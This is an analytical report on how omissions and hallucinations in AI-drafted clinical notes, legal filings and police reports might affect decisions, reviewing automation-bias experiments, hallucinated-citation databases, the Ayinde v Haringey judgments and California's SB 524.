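*Beyond Words* points out that one note has "with 10/10 pain" where the other has "stating he has 10/10 pain". This complicates the advice to record who said what, because the second wording names the source but can sound sceptical, as can "the patient states" in edited AI drafts. The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from "stating", but a version that changed only that word would be easy to run.

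### Doctors reading AI drafts and advice

The second study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians checked AI-drafted replies to patients, comes closest to testing whether omissions in an AI draft affect what a doctor does. Each of the four flawed drafts had a problem that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed, and only one physician fixed all four (PCMED Project). According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without edits. Since at least 65% of physicians missed each problem, some must have edited a draft without fixing its problem.

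Of the 20 physicians, 90% called the drafts trustworthy. This opinion was partly deserved, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. The researchers had no clumsily worded drafts for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether fluent writing also increased trust. The study ended when the physician sent the reply, so it can't show what a patient would have done after reading it.

Pointing out omissions helps only if the reader acts on them. In *CARE*, software highlighted source sentences that an AI summary had left out. The share of true omissions covered rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, but this apparently includes omissions that the software highlighted and the clinicians did not identify. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. All three clinicians also co-authored the study.

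The evidence that doctors follow wrong AI advice is stronger. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which one group got error-free advice and the other got advice with planted errors. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the errors affected three of six cases, and that average accuracy was 73.3% in the group given errors and 84.9% in the other group. If the errors didn't affect accuracy on the other three cases, accuracy on the cases with errors fell by about 23 percentage points.

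Wrong advice can sway readers even without fluent text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. According to the review, fluent, assured language plausibly makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but none of the studies it covers had tested this directly.

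### Changing the form of the advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. A control group worked without AI, while the others saw GPT-4's advice presented in one of three forms.

| Form of the advice | Cases where the AI's first choice was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
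|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 13 of 20 | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the last improvement over the control group was statistically significant. Radiologists gave the same wrong answer as the AI far more often when they saw the ranked list, even though it looks like the most cautious form because it offers alternatives.

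That comparison is less convincing because the AI got different cases wrong in each format, and radiologists counted as "following" its advice if they gave the same diagnosis, which they might have done without help. The advice was also slightly more accurate in the step-by-step format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format's advantage was no longer significant. Presentation may matter, but this experiment can't separate the effect of wording from that of the advice's quality.

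Results from simulated cases may not carry over to a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial that compared notes by doctors with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The paper overstates this result by calling it compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt AI-written content. A comparison of whole notes could miss one copied error, and doctors may adopt an assessment that matches their own. Still, the trial gives no sign that the chatbot broadly influenced doctors' decisions.

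### Court staff and judges

The legal experiments address the effect of wording less directly. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a tool for cases in which the defendant has not responded and the plaintiff asks to win by default. The tool checks each legal requirement and backs its recommendation with quotations from the filings. On requirements that needed a long search, it cut reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%.

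This is a good result for a tool that works from a fixed list, since reviewers can see a verdict on every requirement. A free-form case summary has no such list to alert them to a missing fact. But the study compared people with and without the tool, so it doesn't show how either group would have responded to different wording.

*Man and Machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who receive AI risk predictions, for example when deciding on pretrial release. These tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far, and the review identifies large gaps in research on how judges respond. Risk predictions are also very different from summaries that omit half of an argument.

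### From the draft to the decision

The claim that an AI system's wording in clinical notes and legal drafts changes decisions depends on four linked steps. Few experiments test more than one step, and none described here traces an omission in an AI-written note or contract clause through to a later reader's decision.

| Step | Clinical notes | Legal drafts |
|---|---|---|
| A model produces the wording | Direct evidence from audits and planted tests | Direct evidence from benchmarks |
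| The wording survives review | Direct for replies to patients, mostly inferred for scribes' notes | Mostly inferred |
| A later reader sees it | Inferred | Inferred |
| The decision changes | Direct for stigmatising notes by people and for wrong AI diagnoses, inferred for omissions and missing actors | Direct for accident stories by people, inferred for lawyers and judges |

The later reader may also be another language model. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tests this by adding a possible diagnosis to a patient's record and comparing AI summaries written with and without it. An evaluator marks whether each summary presents the diagnosis as confirmed, as possible or not at all. If a model changes "possible" to "confirmed", a doctor who reads only the summary will not see that the diagnosis was uncertain. In a pilot check, however, a clinician judged only 14 of 24 added diagnoses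 to be overstatements and most of the others to be reasonable given the record, so passing on an added diagnosis is not always an error.

Any estimate of harm depends heavily on the missing steps. Strict review in the census by Fox and colleagues found an omission in about 154 of every 1,000 notes. If two-thirds of those survived review, as the errors in Biro's messages did, about 103 would remain. Suppose a later clinician needs the missing fact in one case out of ten and decides wrongly half the time without it. The result is about five wrong decisions per 1,000 notes. If the clinician needs the fact in only one case out of 100, the result is about one wrong decision per 2,000 notes. Nobody has measured how often clinicians need the missing fact or how often they decide wrongly without it.

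An experiment could measure how an omission in a clinical note affects prescribing. Researchers could give clinicians an invented note about a woman with stomach pain, tell them that an endoscopy has found an infected ulcer, and ask them to prescribe. One group would get a note that includes her penicillin allergy, and another would get the AI scribe's version, which omits it. The researchers would count how many in each group chose amoxicillin, a penicillin, without first asking about allergies, then ask whether anything had seemed to be missing. A third group would get the same incomplete note in clumsier prose, to test whether fluent writing makes clinicians less likely to ask.

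## Court, police and incident records

Court judgments, police files and incident reports cover documents that caused enough trouble for an official to write about them. The experiments on readers ended before anyone came to harm, but these records can show real consequences, such as fines, dismissed claims and lawyers reported to their regulator. A defect usually gets into the records only if someone notices it and complains, which is far more likely for some defects than for others.

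### Counting invented citations

Courts have documented citations of nonexistent cases better than any other defect. Damien Charlotin, who has taught legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on content that AI had invented. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database leaves out fake citations that have no link to AI. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and covers the United States best because court information is easier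 to get there. The total therefore counts only the decisions he has found, and is weak evidence of how many filings contain invented citations.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Adding the first quarter's 462 gives 1,406. On 17 May, halfway through the second quarter, the database listed 1,455 cases, only 49 more than that, but the second quarter now has 435. If the figures go by the date of the decision, he probably found many of the spring cases months later, and the autumn figures will grow too.

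Other counts use different rules for what to include. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations by May 2026, and the number was growing every year. In the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents. People without a lawyer account for 64% of them and lawyers for 18%, while the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

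Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025, not just those a judge had complained about, and found no spike in invalid citations. Roughly 6% were defective across all years, including those before lawyers had chatbots, according to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026).

Human error on that scale could easily hide citations invented by AI. If a million citations include 60,000 defective ones, another 1,000 invented by AI would raise the rate only from 6.0% to 6.1%. Sobel and colleagues also say that software has great difficulty telling an AI's invention from a person's mistake.

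### Ayinde v Haringey

An English case with two judgments shows how long invented citations can go unnoticed and how little a court may learn about where they came from. The first judgment is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025).

In August 2024 a homeless man with kidney disease went to court because Haringey council had not housed him while his case was under review. His barrister's written grounds cited five cases that did not exist. One of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates.

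In October a deputy judge let the claim proceed and ordered the council, which had filed no defence, to house the man in the meantime. Nobody raised the citations until February 2025, more than five months after the date on the grounds, when a new member of the council's legal staff asked for copies of the cases. The council also pointed out that the grounds were wrong to state that the Housing Act required a council to provide accommodation during a review. Under the Act, a council "may" do so.

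The man's lawyers replied that these were "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them. In April Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. He also had both of them referred to their regulators. He thought one of the arguments supported by a fake case was good, and asked why anyone would put a fake case in.

Two more judges considered the lawyers' conduct that June. The barrister denied using AI tools for her research, though she accepted that she might have picked up AI summaries from a search engine without realising. She had deleted her list of cases on a colleague's advice, so nobody could trace the citations. In the High Court's view, she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court, but the judges decided against proceedings, partly because these couldn't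 easily settle the facts. Even this thoroughly documented case therefore never established whether AI had written the citations.

The second judgment also describes an incident that might otherwise have left no public record. In April 2025 another barrister stood in for her at a County Court hearing and pointed out that her documents cited several non-existent cases. The judge wrote to her head of chambers, accepted assurances and did not report her to the regulator. The High Court learned of the incident because she disclosed it.

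### Why omissions rarely reach a judgment

Invented cases come to light because the other side gains by discrediting a brief and can easily search a law database to confirm whether a case exists. Software can check citations too. In a test reported in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, GPT-5 with access to legal databases and the web caught every non-existent citation, 82.6% of misquotations and 84.0% of citations that misrepresented a real case.

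*Is this Citation on Point?* argues that the harder problem is a real case that doesn't support the argument it is cited for. Such an error can remain after a correction, as it did in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking its citations, and filed a new version. The new version dropped the quotation marks around the invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, and the opponents had to write to the court again.

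Nobody can look up an argument that a brief leaves out. The opponent may have thought of it but has no reason to mention it, and the client usually doesn't know it was available. The judge mostly rules on the arguments the parties made. The opponent does have a reason to raise an omitted decision that hurts the client's case, but the judge may then treat the omission as an ordinary disagreement about the law and never ask how the lawyer wrote the brief.

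A missing exception in a contract matters only if the parties disagree about it, which may happen years later or never, and they may settle in private. If they go to court, the judge has to decide what the clause means but doesn't need to find out which software drafted it. Even then, Charlotin's database wouldn't include the case, because the clause contains nothing invented.

The effect on the record can be large. For example, a hypothetical set of 100 AI-drafted documents contains ten false citations and ten serious omissions.

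| | In the documents | Share that comes to light | In the record, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| False citations | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Serious omissions | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |

The two defects are equally common, but the record shows 16 times as many false citations. If each omission has an independent 5% chance of coming to light, there is also a good chance that the record shows none at all:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

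Trends can mislead in the same way. Suppose a new version of the software produces five false citations and 15 serious omissions. The documents still contain 20 defects, but the record now includes, on average, four false citations and 0.75 omissions, so the recorded total falls from 8.5 to 4.75. A real fall in Charlotin's numbers would be good news about invented citations, but it couldn't show whether filings had otherwise improved.

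### Police reports and the first draft

A police officer who signs a report may later have to testify about what it describes, so it matters which words are the officer's own. The software Draft One drafts reports from body-camera audio and leaves gaps for the officer to deal with. The officer must also review and finalise the text, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of a bill on such software.

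A signed police report alone doesn't show whether a detail came from the AI draft or from the officer. Suppose a report states that a suspect clenched his fists, but nobody on the recording mentions it. If the phrase was in the draft, the software made it up and the officer left it in. If it wasn't, the officer added it, presumably from memory. A defence lawyer would ask very different questions in the two cases. The video might show whether the man clenched his fists, but it wouldn't show whether the software or the officer wrote the phrase.

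| What the agency has kept | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Signed report | What the officer vouched for |
| Signed report and recording | Which statements the recording supports, and what the report leaves out |
| Signed report and first draft | Which words the officer added, deleted or left alone |
| All three | Whether the officer corrected the software's errors, missed them or added new ones |

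EFF, which campaigns against these products, argues that their makers deliberately obscured which words came from the AI. That would make it hard to catch an officer who lied about which passages the software wrote.

California's governor approved SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). Under the law, whose text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 524*, an officer must sign any police report written wholly or partly by AI. The police agency must keep the first AI draft, name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of the report. For as long as it keeps the report, the agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings the AI worked from.

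Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reported that the notice must appear on every page. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department gives its staff the same instruction in its *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The California law also allows agencies to put the notice in the body of the text.

EFF supported the law because judges, defence lawyers and auditors can compare the retained draft with the final report. But the law defines the first draft as the initial text that AI produced on its own, so if an officer discards that text and generates another, the agency doesn't seem to have to keep the second one. An auditor could then mistake the software's new wording for the officer's. The law's definition of AI covers systems that draft from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, but it may not cover a chatbot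 that drafts from facts an officer types in.

A retained draft also has limited use against the officer in court. Under SB 524, a draft is not the officer's statement, so a lawyer may struggle to argue that the officer changed their story because the report differs from the draft. This is fair to an officer who was correcting the software's mistake.

An officer's signature, like a claim-level fact check, does not show that a report is complete, because the officer can honestly verify every fact in a report that omits the suspect's injury.

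None of these rules shows whether AI-drafted reports are better or worse than the ones officers write unaided. To find out, researchers could show officers the same staged incident and randomly assign half of them to use the software. They could then score all the reports against one list of important facts, including some that were visible but nobody mentioned aloud. If they kept the first drafts, they could also see which gaps the officers had filled.

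### Clinical incidents and claims

An omission in a clinical note is harder to trace to the AI scribe that made it. If a patient reacts badly to amoxicillin long after a scribe left out a penicillin allergy, the hospital will probably record a prescribing error. To link the error to the scribe, an investigator would have to find the old note, learn that software had drafted it, and compare it with another record of the visit. The recording may no longer exist. A low number of incident reports, complaints or lawsuits about scribes would therefore be weak evidence that the notes are complete.

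Lawsuits may also be misleading about what went wrong. Roth and Ayers (2026), in *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, describe a psychiatrist who assesses a patient's suicide risk thoroughly but signs an AI-written note that doesn't reflect the assessment. If the patient later dies by suicide, the note could expose the psychiatrist to liability despite good care. The claim would appear to be about a poor assessment, when the actual fault was an omission by the scribe.

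Small differences in wording can matter when a clinical note is used in court. Roth and Ayers contrast "patient denies suicidal ideation", which implies that the psychiatrist asked directly, with "patient does not endorse suicidal ideation", which leaves that open. A psychiatrist may use the second on purpose. If an AI scribe writes the first when nobody asked the question, the note is false evidence of what happened.

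A note can also have the opposite problem of looking too complete. Psychiatrists rarely describe a patient's appearance or movements aloud, so a scribe has to infer them from speech. In another of Roth and Ayers's examples, a severely depressed patient is visibly slowed but answers coherently. The scribe records normal movement and writes an assessment that supports outpatient care. An investigator who read the note later would have little reason to question the observation or the plan, because they agree with each other.

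Roth and Ayers want scribes to label which parts of a note they transcribed and which they inferred. Such labels would help an investigator much as the first draft of a police report would. Their article is a Personal View based on clinical experience and selected literature. These cases are illustrations, so they show how a claim could arise but not how often one does.

### Who answers for a signed text

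Professional rules generally hold the person who signs a document responsible for it, even if software drafted it. According to Roth and Ayers, current malpractice law makes a physician who signs a note fully responsible for its contents. In the second *Ayinde* judgment, the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work.

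Output from specialist software still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which leading AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

The rules for solicitors in England also prohibit misleading the court by omission and require solicitors to point out relevant cases that are likely to affect the outcome. But the duty to point out cases covers only those the solicitor knows about. If an AI-written memo leaves out an unfavourable decision, a solicitor who relies on the memo may never learn of it. Failing to cite the decision might still breach the separate duty to provide a competent service, but the omission may go unnoticed.

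A court can criticise a lawyer publicly, impose costs or report the lawyer to a regulator. Contempt is punishable by up to two years in prison, and deliberate deception can be a crime punishable by up to life. Professional sanctions don't apply to people who represent themselves, the largest group in Lee's collection. When an unrepresented man in Western Australia cited fictitious cases in 2023, the court dismissed his appeal but imposed no penalty, according to Charlotin's database.

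A common objection is that a signature proves who is responsible for a text but not that they reviewed it, and *Ayinde* supports this. The law centre did not usually check the citations that barristers gave it. When the council complained, the barrister drafted a reply and the supervising solicitor approved it, asking only for "me" and "I" to be changed to "we". A paralegal made those changes and sent the reply.

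Mr Justice Ritchie could not have known from the documents before him that the paralegal hadn't written the reply. The lawyers later disclosed their internal emails, and the second court cleared her of any fault. Without those emails, the official record would still show the wrong author.

Nobody knows how typical the law centre was. Garner points out in *Bryan Garner on Words* that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations. Some courts now want a more specific promise. UNC Law Library cites a 2026 court rule change that requires filers to verify that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could truthfully make that promise about a brief that omits the best argument.

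The citation cases give little support to the idea that people check more carefully when they will have to answer for mistakes, though supporters of signatures can plausibly argue this. Liu and colleagues found that fabricated citations kept increasing despite predictions that sanctions would deter them. Charlotin mostly credits better software for the apparent fall since then.

A hospital or law firm that wants proof that staff review AI drafts has to gather it separately, by planting omissions in drafts to see whether reviewers catch them or by checking a random sample of signed documents, including ones nobody has complained about.
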